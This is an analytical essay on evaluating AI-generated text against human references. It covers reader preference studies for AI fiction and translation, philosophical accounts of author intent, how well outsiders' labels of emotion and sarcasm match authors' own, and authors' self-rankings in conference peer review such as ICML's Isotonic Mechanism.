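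*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) has a similar result for ordinary questions and answers. 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. They considered the AI answer less human-looking in 93.3% of comparisons but still preferred it in 60.4%. They answered both questions on the same screen, so one answer could have influenced the other. Even so, people can evidently prefer an answer that they suspect a machine wrote.

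When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the MFA writers which passages were AI-written, several lost confidence in their own judgment. One realised that they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have passed over something newer for something easier. Others decided that the value of writing lay in the process and the intention behind it. They may have said this to save face after an unwelcome result, or they may have believed it all along. If they had, the experiment could not have captured that belief, because a judge who doesn't know who wrote a passage can't take the writer's intention into account.

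The human opponents in the experiment were all imitators, not Munro or Rooney themselves, because judges might have recognised the original passages or found them online. The comparison was a fair test of imitation, because both sides had the same instructions and the humans had time, training and a fee. It shows that a model trained on Rooney's books can produce a short passage that people prefer to a talented student's imitation of her. It does not show whether they would prefer it to Rooney's own writing, and 450 words are too few to show whether the model or the student could sustain a novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues also point to a New York Times quiz from 2026, in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI. That lead is small, and these passages were also short.

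### Published translators

Translation allows a better comparison with professional work, because the human version of a published novel has been paid for and edited. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) used the openings, about 8,000 words each, of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels whose English translations came out in 2025 or 2026. They chose new books so that the translations were less likely to be in the models' training data.

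Two AI agents, one running Claude Opus 4.6 and the other GPT-5.4, produced the machine translations. The first studied the text and wrote guidelines on matters such as tone and terminology. The second translated it piece by piece. Both then reviewed the pieces and sent weak ones back for revision. A final review covered the whole excerpt.

The judges were 15 keen readers who reported reading between 12 and 120 books a year. The researchers tried to match them with genres they liked and paid them $110 a book. Each judge read one version straight through, as they would a novel, then the other, and said which they would rather go on reading. At least a day later, they compared the two versions in chunks of about 300 words. Two judges read each book, each starting with a different version.

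Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons of whole excerpts and in 522 of 772 comparisons of chunks. Only the second result was statistically significant, but the proportions are close (63% and 68%), and the main difference is the number of comparisons. Readers also found the human translations smoother and more acceptable as published books. Still, after 54% of readings of the machine translations, they were fairly or very willing to continue, compared with 66% for the human versions. One reader described a human translation as "having soul", and another called a machine translation "translation for dummies". The machine's quality varied more within a single book, which a 450-word test would tend to miss.

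Prejudice against AI probably doesn't explain why readers preferred the human translations. They tended to prefer whichever version they thought was human, but they identified the machine correctly only 17 times out of 30, so this bias would have helped the machine almost as often as the translator. Automatic measures, including other language models acting as judges, favoured the machine translations, so a developer who relied on them would have reported a win over the human reference.

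These results don't reverse those of the fiction experiment, because the conditions differed in ways that could have helped the humans. The translators competed against a model with no special training on any author's books, the excerpts were nearly twenty times as long, and the human text was a professional's published work. Neither experiment's quality judgments could show whether the writing matched the author's intent. The readers of the translations compared two English texts with each other, not with the French, Polish or Japanese. If a novelist had written an awkward sentence on purpose and the translator had smoothed it out, the readers would probably have preferred the smoother sentence.

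### What only the author knows

A judge can usually check a summary against the original, but that doesn't solve the problem when the author knows more than the original contains. Lai and colleagues told their judges to give a summary no more than five out of seven for accuracy if it included anything the post did not mention. They also report that many of the TL;DRs included such details, as the 18-year-old's did with "obviously mutual" in the OpenAI experiment.

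The rule guards against invention, but it is harder on posters than on models. A model has only the post to work from, so any detail it adds is likely to be a guess, and it can avoid the penalty by sticking to the text. The poster was there, so an extra detail from them is quite likely to be true and may be exactly what a reader would want to know. Posters can therefore lose to a model for including something it couldn't have known. How far this explains the Reddit result is uncertain, because judges gave the overall score separately and were free to overlook a low mark for accuracy.

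Judges who have not read the original will miss even more. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of 150 novels by nine models, among them GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with plot summaries written by volunteers on Wikipedia, matching each sentence to the chapters it described. The models' summaries concentrated more on the end of the book than the volunteers' did. That is not necessarily a fault, because the volunteers' balance may not be the novelist's either. But someone comparing two fluent plot summaries of a book they have never read would have no way to notice the difference or to decide which balance the novelist would have wanted.

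The conditions in the table can overlap. The Reddit comparisons, for instance, combined hasty references with judges who knew only what was in the post.

| Condition | What a model's win supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or repurposed reference, such as the TL;DRs in Lai and colleagues | Judges like the model's text more than the text that already existed | Whether the model would beat a person who was trying to do the same task |
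| Commissioned reference, such as the MFA writers' passages in Chakrabarty and colleagues | The model can beat capable people who have the same instructions | Whether it would beat the original author, or win over a longer text |
| Expert judges | The text satisfies people who notice technique as well as ease of reading | Whether other readers would agree, and whether the experts' shared taste is right |
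| Judges who lack the author's knowledge | The text reads well and, if they have the source, appears to match it | Whether it is true to what the author knew and meant |

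## Author intent: what it is and how well outsiders recover it

A judge who sees only a post and its summary can't know everything the author knew. How much this matters depends on what "author intent" means and how often outsiders guess it correctly anyway.

### Four senses of intent

"Intent" covers at least four things. *Meaning* is what the author was trying to say. In the philosopher Paul Grice's influential 1957 analysis, to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to affect an audience, partly through the audience's recognising that intention. *Purpose* is what the text was for, such as getting advice or making friends laugh. *Feeling* is the emotion or attitude behind it. *Approval* is what the author would accept on seeing it, even if they would never have thought of writing it.

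These usually agree, but any two can differ. For *iSarcasm*, a collection of sarcastic tweets, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for examples of their own, with an explanation of the sarcasm and a version that made the same point without it. One user had asked another account whether all its drivers take a course on how to tailgate. The user's explanation was a complaint that tailgating is just bad driving, while the non-sarcastic version requested that the account ask its drivers to stop. A summary that reported the complaint but left out the request could get the meaning right and miss the purpose.

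Readers can understand what a sentence says and still misjudge what its writer felt. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) describes an experiment in which crowd workers wrote about an event that had caused them a particular emotion, and other people tried to work out which emotion it was. Most readers of "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt" thought the writer was sad, but the writer was proud.

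The woman who was about to shop for a wedding dress made her feeling clear, but her purpose was unclear even to her.

What an author approves of can differ from what they meant, what they felt and what they wanted to achieve. A student who wrote that a war was "inevitable" may approve of a rewrite that says "likely" because she realises it is the better claim, even though it isn't what she meant. A tenant who is furious about a broken fridge may want a letter to the landlord that shows no anger. The man with the beach date might refuse to post a summary that made him sound desperate, even though it might bring him more tips, which was his purpose.

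### Does intent fix what a text means?

Critics and philosophers have disagreed about author intent since the 1940s. The best-known argument against relying on it is *The Intentional Fallacy*, by the literary critic Wimsatt and the philosopher Beardsley (1946). They held that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a work of literature. If a poet succeeded, the poem itself shows what he was trying to do. If he failed, the poem doesn't show his intention, and a critic who finds it in his letters has learned about the poet rather than the poem. They compared a poem to a pudding or a machine, which people judge by whether it works.

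Wimsatt and Beardsley give the example of a verse by John Donne in which the "moving of th'earth" brings harm and fear. One critic relied largely on what Donne had read and, knowing of his interest in the new astronomy, took this to be the earth's movement around the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley relied on the poem's wording and thought it was an earthquake. People in the verse try to reckon what the movement "did and meant", so it must be over, while the earth never stops going round the sun.

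Wimsatt and Beardsley also argued that an author who improves a draft comes closer to the original intention only in the very abstract sense of having wanted to write something better. The specific intention behind the first draft was different. By this reasoning, the student's approval of "likely" is poor evidence of what she meant by "inevitable".

Irony is a problem for their position. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation*, many people took Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters* as a sincere attack when it came out, and the only ground for calling it ironic seems to be that Defoe intended it so. Beardsley later replied that irony has to be possible for readers to understand. His reply rules out irony nobody could detect, but it doesn't help much with irony that many people miss.

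The literary critic E. D. Hirsch was the chief defender of author intent. In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), as Public Discourse quotes it, he set out to rehabilitate the "sensible belief" that "a text means what its author meant". In *The Aims of Interpretation* (1976), he separated a text's meaning from its significance, which is how that meaning relates to anything outside it, such as another period, another person's mind or a different set of values. Only significance changes from reader to reader. Hirsch thought that without a stable meaning nobody could know anything about a text, and he recalled a theorist who denied that correct interpretation was possible and then complained that Hirsch had misinterpreted him. Meaning in Hirsch's sense also includes tone and feeling.

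Hirsch accepted that a string of words can support many meanings and that readers are free to ignore the one the author had in mind. He argued on ethical grounds that they should look for it. He also thought that they could find it, though never with complete certainty.

Most defenders of author intent let it choose only among meanings that the words can bear. Without that limit, an author could make any words mean anything, as Humpty Dumpty claims to do in *Through the Looking-Glass*. *In Defence of Moderate Actual Intentionalism* repeats Beardsley's objection that a blue sculpture doesn't become pink because the artist says it is. Some philosophers add that the intended meaning must also fit reasonably well with the rest of the work, since the first limit may be too loose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Agatha Christie announcing that Hercule Poirot is a clever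 Martian in disguise, which nothing in the novels rules out.

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson takes a middle position, hypothetical intentionalism, which holds that a work means whatever a suitably informed audience would most reasonably suppose the author intended. The audience knows the public facts about the author and the circumstances of the work but not the contents of private diaries. Readers who know something about Jonathan Swift and the Ireland of his day will conclude that *A Modest Proposal*, which recommends selling poor children as food, is satire. If two guesses are equally well supported, Levinson favors the one that makes the work better.

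According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levinson treats what an author meant and what the work means as separate questions, so a diary that proved the best guess about the author's intention wrong would not change the work's meaning. *Examining Hypothetical Intentionalism* (2025) finds his view more plausible than theories that rely on actual intentions, but finds problems in applying it to what is true within a story.

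He does let the author's actual intention decide what kind of text something is. A list of groceries written as a shopping list isn't an experimental story, however well it would read as one.

### From literary theory to training labels

None of these writers was discussing how to train a language model, but applying their positions to training would require different data for each. A first-party label comes from the person whose text, feeling or need is in question, and a third-party label is the same judgment made by an outsider, human or model.

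Wimsatt and Beardsley, the most famous critics of authorial intent, would presumably accept third-party labels from good readers for a poem and give the poet's own verdict no special weight. But they made an exception for "practical messages", which succeed only if the audience correctly infers the intention. Requests for advice, emails and medicine leaflets are all practical messages, and someone has to know the intention behind one to check whether a reader has inferred it. So Wimsatt and Beardsley would accept that the author's intent matters for much of what people use language models to write.

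Hirsch would make the first-party label the target and treat third-party labels as estimates of it. Whether a summary helps a particular reader would be a matter of significance, so a developer would have to collect that judgment separately. If, as Hirsch concedes, nothing in a text obliges anyone to follow the author, a developer who trains for author intent has chosen whom to serve and has to defend that choice.

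Under Levinson's theory, outsiders would still be the judges, but they would have to be suitably informed. OpenAI's workers, who had a glossary of Reddit slang, did not obviously meet that standard for a Reddit post. Regular users of the forum who could see the whole thread would come closer. The poster would also decide whether "Emma music gud yes very love magic" was a joke or an attempt at a summary, so a rater who marked it down for poor coverage may have misclassified it. However, *Defending Hypothetical Intentionalism* (Levinson, 2010) defends the view for literature and film, and it is less attractive for everyday requests. A man who wanted tips for his date and got only sympathy won't care that sympathy was the most reasonable guess at what he wanted. Preferring the interpretation that makes a work better would also make the result depend on the judges' taste again.

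### How well outsiders read feelings

Researchers can test third-party labels by comparing them with the author's own. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 recent posts from 123 American social media users, who marked every emotion that each of their posts expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from a screenshot. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the same screenshots and similar instructions.

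Two measures of success need explaining. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the emotions a judge named that the author had also named, with recall, the share of the author's emotions that the judge found:

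F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For individual emotions, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45. The other scores, averaged over all the emotions, were:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders like the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Outsiders unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

People identified an author's emotions slightly better when they shared the author's age, gender and race. The models identified many more of the authors' emotions than people did, but the emotions they identified were no more likely to be right than those identified by outsiders who shared these traits with the author. When Li and colleagues gave the models the author's age, gender and race, the score on a typical post didn't change.

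These scores don't mean that outsiders misunderstood two-thirds of the posts, because someone who chose "joy" where the author had chosen "excitement" got no credit, and rare emotions counted as much as common ones. Judges did very well on posts with an explicit phrase such as "thank you", but badly on posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the author had marked as love, excitement and optimism. Many of the misread posts came from Reddit discussions and lacked the surrounding conversation. In other cases, the author had marked an emotional-sounding post as neutral. Some of the authors' labels looked careless, and authors can be wrong about their own work, but Li and colleagues couldn't verify what anyone had felt.

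*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models and longer texts. The researchers collected 1,000 accounts of emotional events. For 500 of them, five outsiders per account answered the same questions as the person who had lived through the event. The six models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models matched or beat the outsiders on some tasks, but did less well at explaining how the person had seen the situation and at recognising positive emotions.

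The human outsiders tended to err in particular directions. They thought the events more urgent than the people who had told the stories did, and they named fewer emotions. They named most emotions less often than the storytellers, but not loneliness, panic, guilt or confusion. Adding raters cancels out random errors but not a bias that most outsiders share.

Outsiders' ratings matched writers' own more closely for shopping reviews. In *Understanding Annotator Perception* (2025), Yeo and Jaidka used 1,400 reviews of expensive purchases whose writers had rated their own experience, and had two outsiders rate each one. The outsiders were fairly good at telling how pleasant or fair the experience had been, and worst at telling how far the reviewer held circumstances responsible for it. Their ratings of what reviewers intended to do next, such as buying again, had a correlation of 0.47 with the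 reviewers' own, so one set of ratings accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.47 squared is 0.22).

Such errors can make models less accurate. When Yeo and Jaidka used outsiders' ratings to help a program predict what reviewers intended to do, it was 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate than with the reviewers' own ratings. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (2021), which had outsiders label short descriptions of events, had already recommended that such labels ideally come from the person who had the experience.

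### Sarcasm meant and sarcasm heard

Sarcasm is a useful test because a reader who misses it may take away the opposite of what the author meant. Oprea and Magdy had three outsiders label each of 459 tweets and took the majority's verdict:

| | Outsiders: sarcastic | Outsiders: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The outsiders missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%), and 50 of the 111 tweets they called sarcastic were sincere (45%). Their F1 score was 0.616.

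Overall, the outsiders' combined verdict agreed with the authors on 83% of the tweets, but calling every tweet sincere would have scored 81%. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was about 0.51. It was lower between any two of the outsiders, from 0.36 to 0.39, so combining three opinions probably did bring the verdict closer to the author's, though the errors in the table remained.

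Collecting tweets that their authors tagged #sarcasm avoids relying on outsiders to identify sarcasm, but it misses sarcastic tweets without the tag. None of the sarcastic tweets that Oprea and Magdy collected had one. They also re-examined an older collection whose creators had removed the tags before showing the tweets to annotators, who judged 58% of the originally tagged tweets not to be sarcastic. A few may have been about sarcasm rather than examples of it, but many authors probably used the tag because they expected readers to miss the sarcasm without it.

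*Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) uses texts with sarcasm ratings from both their writers and outsiders. Volunteers imagined being friends with Steve, who in one situation gives them a watering can for their birthday although they own no plants. They typed what they would say to him, and only afterwards rated how sarcastic they had been. Four or six outsiders then rated each reply. The writers found sarcasm in 31% of replies and the outsiders in 34%, but the two groups could still have disagreed about many individual replies.

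Jang and Frassinelli trained three small language models on each set of labels. Given only the reply, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.67 at predicting the writers' labels and between 0.69 and 0.70 at predicting the outsiders'. The researchers attribute the difference to outsiders having to rely on cues in the wording, which a model can also learn. The outsiders' labels may also have been steadier because several people rated each reply.

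The gap is small, but it points to a risk in how developers choose data. Labels look good when people agree on them and models can learn them. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) reports earlier findings that annotators agree more when they label texts from the reader's point of view. A team that kept the most consistent labels could therefore drift away from what authors meant without noticing.

In the shopping study, however, a model predicted the reviewers' own ratings of pleasantness much better than it predicted the outsiders' (an F1 of 0.74 against 0.56). The reviewers had answered detailed questions about their experience, so their text may have conveyed more of it than a tweet or a quick reply would.

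### The limit on reading intent from text

Some of these errors come from inattention or lack of skill, but others would remain however good the judge. Suppose two people post exactly the same words: "First date tomorrow and I'm terrified. Help!" One wants reassurance and the other wants tips. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A judge who sees only the words has the same information about both posters.
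2. The judge must therefore choose the same reply as best for both.
3. The posters want different replies, so the judge is wrong about at least one of them.
4. If many people post these words, the judge can learn how common each aim is, but not which poster has which.

If 60% of such posters want tips, a judge does best by choosing tips every time, and is right 60% of the time. Choosing tips for a random 60% of posters would be worse, with a success rate of 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. In general, for texts t and aims a,

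best possible accuracy = Σ P(t) × max P(a | t)

where the sum runs over all texts, and for each one the judge picks whichever aim is most common among people who write it.

First-party labels don't remove this limit. Suppose every poster compares a reply full of tips with a reassuring one, and 60% choose the tips. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that sees only the post will score tips higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the difference. With the drift penalty from the OpenAI experiment, the best strategy multiplies the imitation model's odds of offering tips over reassurance by e^(0.405/β), which is about 3,300 for β = 0.05. If the imitation model offered the two equally often, the fully trained model would offer reassurance to about one poster in 3,300, although 40% of them want it.

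Third-party labels can add another error. If raters assume that nearly everyone who writes "Help!" wants tips, the reward model will learn that assumption instead of the actual 60%. First-party labels would correct the proportion, but the model still couldn't tell the two posters apart.

The damage is smaller when a single reply can serve both aims. Here are some invented ratings out of seven:

| Reply | Poster who wants tips | Poster who wants reassurance | Average, if 60% want tips |
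|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | 7 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Reassurance | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Some of each | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

A model trained on ratings like these would offer some of each, and each poster would lose only one point. Some aims are harder to combine. For example, a model that has to put a sarcastic-looking tweet into plain words must decide whether the author was being sarcastic.

This limit can apply to long posts as well as to short texts like Li and colleagues' example, "I got a cup of coffee." Two people will hardly ever write the same long post word for word, but a long post can still leave the author's purpose open, as the one about the wedding dress did. None of the experiments above measured how much of outsiders' error is unavoidable. At least some of it is avoidable, because the language models in Li and colleagues' study identified more of the authors' emotions than people did from the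 same screenshots.

### Context, history and asking

Judges could do better with information beyond the text. If they also have information c, then P(a | t) in the formula becomes P(a | t, c). The best possible accuracy can't fall, because a judge can ignore c, and it rises whenever c would change the judge's best guess. If one of the two posters wrote last week that she was sick of dating advice, a judge who knows this can stop offering her tips.

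Experiments have so far found only small benefits from context, but they haven't tested it very well. When Jang and Frassinelli gave their models the situation along with the reply, scores rose by 0.01 to 0.03. The models were small and several years old, and the researchers warned that the way they had joined the two texts might have affected the result. Everyone in a group had also responded to the same situations, so knowing the situation may suggest that sarcasm is likely, but it can't show which of two people who typed the same reply was being sarcastic.

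An author's history is more promising, since it differs from person to person. For *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), Oprea and Magdy collected tweets that people had posted before the one in question. They later described the results of models that use such context as encouraging, and added that the labels in all of this research came from outside annotators, hashtags or both. Where annotators supplied the labels, a better score means a better prediction of what outsiders perceive, which may differ from what the author intended.

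Asking the author is the most direct method, and the explanations that Oprea and Magdy collected include facts that even an excellent reader couldn't have got from the tweets. One tweet thanks someone for being "so entertaining" at a book signing in Edinburgh and mentions catching a flight. The tweeter explained that the writer at the signing had berated them for supposedly lying about having to leave for Singapore straight afterwards. Another tweet says that five thousand will "do him for a while". According to the explanation, the man had cashed in a bet early for that amount and missed out on 295,000.

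A model can also ask when its user is the author. Asking the two frightened posters "Do you want tips, or just to hear that it'll be fine?" would raise the best possible accuracy from 60% to nearly 100%, but add a short delay. Asking isn't possible with old posts whose authors nobody can reach. It may also fail with someone like the woman shopping for a wedding dress, who had already said she didn't know.

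Some philosophers object to consulting authors at all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that anyone who writes for the public intends the text to be understandable without further help, so consulting the author goes against the author's own wishes. Defenders of the author reply that not every writer intends this, and that wanting a text to stand by itself is different from wanting nobody to ask about it. A poster who writes a TL;DR probably wants it to stand by itself, but it doesn't follow that he would mind if a developer asked him what he meant before training a model to replace it.

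An author can often answer questions about meaning, purpose and feeling before a model has produced anything, but can only approve of a result after seeing it. The student who wrote "inevitable" could have explained exactly what she meant, but she might not have known that she would prefer "likely" until she saw it.

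## Authors as judges of their own work

Authors have authority over what they meant, but this doesn't make them reliable judges of how their writing affects readers. The student who wrote "inevitable" knows better than anyone else what she meant by it. But whether the sentence worked depends on what her teacher took from it, which she can only predict. The man with the beach date knew all about his three-year relationship and still summed it up in a line that could make a stranger think it had just ended.

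Authors' authority has limits too, since they forget, answer carelessly and sometimes lie. An outsider who suspects this usually has little evidence to check the author's account against, whereas anybody can test a prediction about readers by asking them.

### Sarcasm by e-mail

In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues tested whether people convey tone as well as they think they do. In one experiment, students worked in pairs. One student sent the other short statements on everyday topics, some sarcastic and some sincere, by e-mail or by voice, and predicted how many the partner would interpret correctly. The partner then guessed the tone of each.

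Senders expected their partners to recognise whether a statement was sarcastic about 78% of the time, typed or spoken. Partners who heard the statements were right about 73% of the time, close to what the speakers expected. Partners who read them were right about 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. All the senders knew which of their statements were sarcastic, but the typists overestimated how well their text conveyed the sarcasm.

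Kruger and colleagues attribute this to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. Someone who types a sarcastic sentence hears it in a sarcastic voice, but the reader sees only the words. Knowing the reader well may not help. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, three later studies found that readers of e-mails and texts often mistook friendly jokes for hostility and caustic remarks for praise.

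The students' statements lacked the conversation that usually surrounds an e-mail, which probably made them harder to understand. Still, the result suggests that while a tweeter's label is good evidence that a tweet was sarcastic, as with the tweets described earlier, the same person's label of "clear" would be much weaker evidence that it was clear.

### Predicting the reviewers

In peer review, authors and outsiders judge the same work on a large scale. The main machine learning conferences review full papers, and acceptance usually counts as final publication. Reviewers judge on request, as raters do, but they also work in the field, like the intended readers.

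Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2021, which received 9,034 submissions. Shortly after the submission deadline, they asked authors to estimate the probability that each of their papers would be accepted, and told them that about 21% of submissions had been accepted over the previous four years. Authors with several papers also ranked them by scientific contribution. The organisers promised that no answer would affect acceptance decisions.

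The median prediction was a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted 25.8% of papers. More than one answer in twenty was 100%. Predictions of up to 35% were fairly accurate, but above that level, papers with higher predictions were not more likely to be accepted. Accepted papers accounted for 27% of the answers, so the authors who replied did not have unusually weak papers. Some authors may have exaggerated for fear that reviewers or co-authors would see their answers.

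Authors' rankings of their own papers were more informative. When the conference accepted only one of two papers an author had ranked, it accepted the higher-ranked one 66% of the time.

Some of those disagreements must come from the reviewers, who are inconsistent themselves. NeurIPS sent a tenth of that year's submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have failed with the other. From these figures, a second committee had roughly a 51% chance of rejecting a paper that the first had accepted, and a 15% chance of accepting one that the first had rejected. Take two unrelated papers, one accepted and one rejected by the first committee. If the second committee also accepted exactly one, it would pick the other paper about

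(0.51 × 0.15) / (0.51 × 0.15 + 0.49 × 0.85) ≈ 15%

of the time. Authors disagreed with the committees about twice as often as that. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because two papers by one person are probably closer in quality than two picked at random, but it suggests that erratic reviewing is not the whole explanation.

Co-authors who had both ranked the same pair of joint papers also disagreed with each other about the order 32% of the time, although both had inside knowledge of the work. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that an objective ranking of papers may be hard or impossible to produce. After seeing the reviews, about half of the authors who answered a follow-up question had changed their view of their own paper, and over 30% of the answers about rejected papers reported a better opinion than before.

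The survey also shows that authors can separate their own opinion of a paper from their forecast of the reviewers' opinion. In 7.4% of comparisons, they expected the reviewers to favour the paper they considered the lesser contribution. When Rastogi and colleagues ordered each author's papers by predicted chance of acceptance, the order matched the decisions about as well as the author's explicit ranking did. So the predictions contained useful information about which paper was better, even though the percentages were far too high.

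### The Isotonic Mechanism

A conference could use that information to correct its reviewers, if authors would give it honestly. The statistician Weijie Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, proposed a way to get it, called the Isotonic Mechanism. It has three steps:

1. Before any reviews come in, each author with several submissions ranks them from best to worst.
2. Reviewers score the papers as usual.
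3. The conference changes the scores as little as possible so that no paper scores higher than one its author ranked above it.

"As little as possible" refers to squared differences. If y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the reviewers' scores in the author's order, the adjusted scores r₁, r₂, …, rₙ minimise

Σ (yᵢ − rᵢ)², subject to r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ

Suppose reviewers give papers A, B and C scores of 6, 7 and 5, and their author ranked them A, B, C from best to worst. The scores contradict the ranking because B is above A. Raising A to 7 or lowering B to 6 would fix this, with a sum of squared changes of 1² = 1. Moving both to 6.5 gives the smallest possible sum, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. C is already below both and stays at 5, so the adjusted scores are 6.5, 6.5 and 5.

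Other rankings would have given other results:

| Author's ranking | A (scored 6) | B (scored 7) | C (scored 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 18 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

The total score never changes, so an author can't gain points by flattering every paper. A ranking that contradicts the reviewers' scores only pulls those scores closer together, so an author who wants a few very high scores should avoid contradicting the reviewers. Since nobody has seen the reviews yet, the best guess at the reviewers' order is the papers' true order.

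Su proves that honest ranking maximises the author's expected benefit under three conditions:

- The author's benefit is the sum of the benefits from each paper, and each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the one before. This is plausible for someone hoping for a talk or a prize, which matter far more than bare acceptance.
- The author knows the true order. An author who is unsure and has to choose between two imperfect rankings still does better with the more accurate one.
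- The reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper, so the author can't predict which one will get the luckier reviews.

An author who cares only about acceptance violates the first condition. If the cut-off is 6, the honest ranking in the table gets two papers accepted, while ranking the weakest paper first gets all three accepted. The author would have to guess the scores in advance to be sure of this, but still has an incentive to misreport, and Su left this as an open problem. An author could also submit an extra, weak paper and rank it last. If the reviewers liked it, the mechanism would transfer some of its points to the papers the author cared about.

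Joint papers give authors another opportunity to lie, because an author can rank a good one last to help papers written without that coauthor. *An Isotonic Mechanism for Overlapping Ownership* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by sorting papers into blocks, so that all papers in a block share a common set of authors, and using only the rankings within each block. Under similar conditions, no author then gains by lying as long as the others are honest. However, the conference has to ignore every comparison between papers in different blocks, even when it is correct.

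### What authors' rankings added

In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried the idea at another large conference. They received rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions. Authors knew that their answers would not affect decisions.

Reviewers gave authors' top-ranked papers an average of 4.80 out of 10 and their bottom-ranked papers 4.50. The gap is small, though far too consistent to be chance. For 42.2% of authors, the bottom-ranked paper scored at least as high as the top-ranked one. On average, these authors had put the probability of this at 36.6%, which was fairly realistic.

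To test the mechanism, Su and colleagues picked one reviewer's score for each paper at random, adjusted it to fit the authors' rankings, and checked how well it predicted the average of the other reviewers' scores. In the version they highlight, the adjustment cut the average squared error by 21%, from 2.57 to 2.02. They were predicting what reviewers in general would say, which they distinguish from a paper's intrinsic merit, so in effect they used authors' knowledge to predict rater preference more accurately.

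Some of this improvement would appear even if authors knew nothing about the quality of their papers. Suppose that two papers are equally good, the reviewers' errors are independent, and the author ranks the papers by tossing a coin. Half the time the ranking contradicts the scores, so the mechanism averages the two scores. Averaging cancels some of the error, and the expected squared error falls by a quarter overall. The 21% is therefore not a measure of how much authors knew.

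In a more direct test, 32 of the 81 ranked papers that ICML chose for talks were among the 81 with the highest adjusted scores. When the researchers reversed the rankings of a random fifth of authors, the overlap fell to 26, so the original rankings carried information. But they hardly helped identify the papers chosen for talks, because the overlap was already 31 with the reviewers' unadjusted scores.

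Later citations are the best evidence that authors know something reviewers don't. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) counted citations of 1,527 of the ranked papers over the following 16 months. Papers that authors had ranked highest received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors. If rankings were unrelated to citations, we would expect about 11, since roughly half of all the papers were some author's first choice.

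Su and colleagues also conclude that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do. For accepted papers, this depends heavily on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors had ranked first and reviewers had scored below the authors' other submissions:

| Average citations | Author's top-ranked | Author's bottom-ranked | Reviewers' top-scored | Reviewers' bottom-scored |
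|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Without that paper, by a rough calculation, the gap for accepted papers would be about 10 citations for authors' rankings and 11 for reviewers' scores. Spotting such a paper is arguably the main purpose of judging papers, but one success could be luck. The result for rejected papers is more robust. The papers that authors ranked highest got nearly twice the citations of those they ranked lowest, while citations barely differed between papers that reviewers scored high and low.

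Authors may also raise the citation counts of their favourite papers by promoting them. The researchers controlled for self-citations and for how early a paper appeared online, but an author who believes in a paper can also give more talks about it. Even so, citations are a rough sign that other researchers found a paper useful, and neither the authors nor the reviewers could see them when they judged the papers.

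### Rankings with consequences

ICML repeated the survey in 2024 and 2025, collecting 3,749 rankings in 2025, and then adopted a cautious version of the idea, which Su and Su describe in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*. The conference calculates the difference between each paper's adjusted and original scores and sorts papers into a few groups by the size of that difference. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, see the group but not whether the authors judged the paper better or worse than the reviewers did. They can then re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer. Ranking is optional, and the adjusted scores do not decide acceptance.

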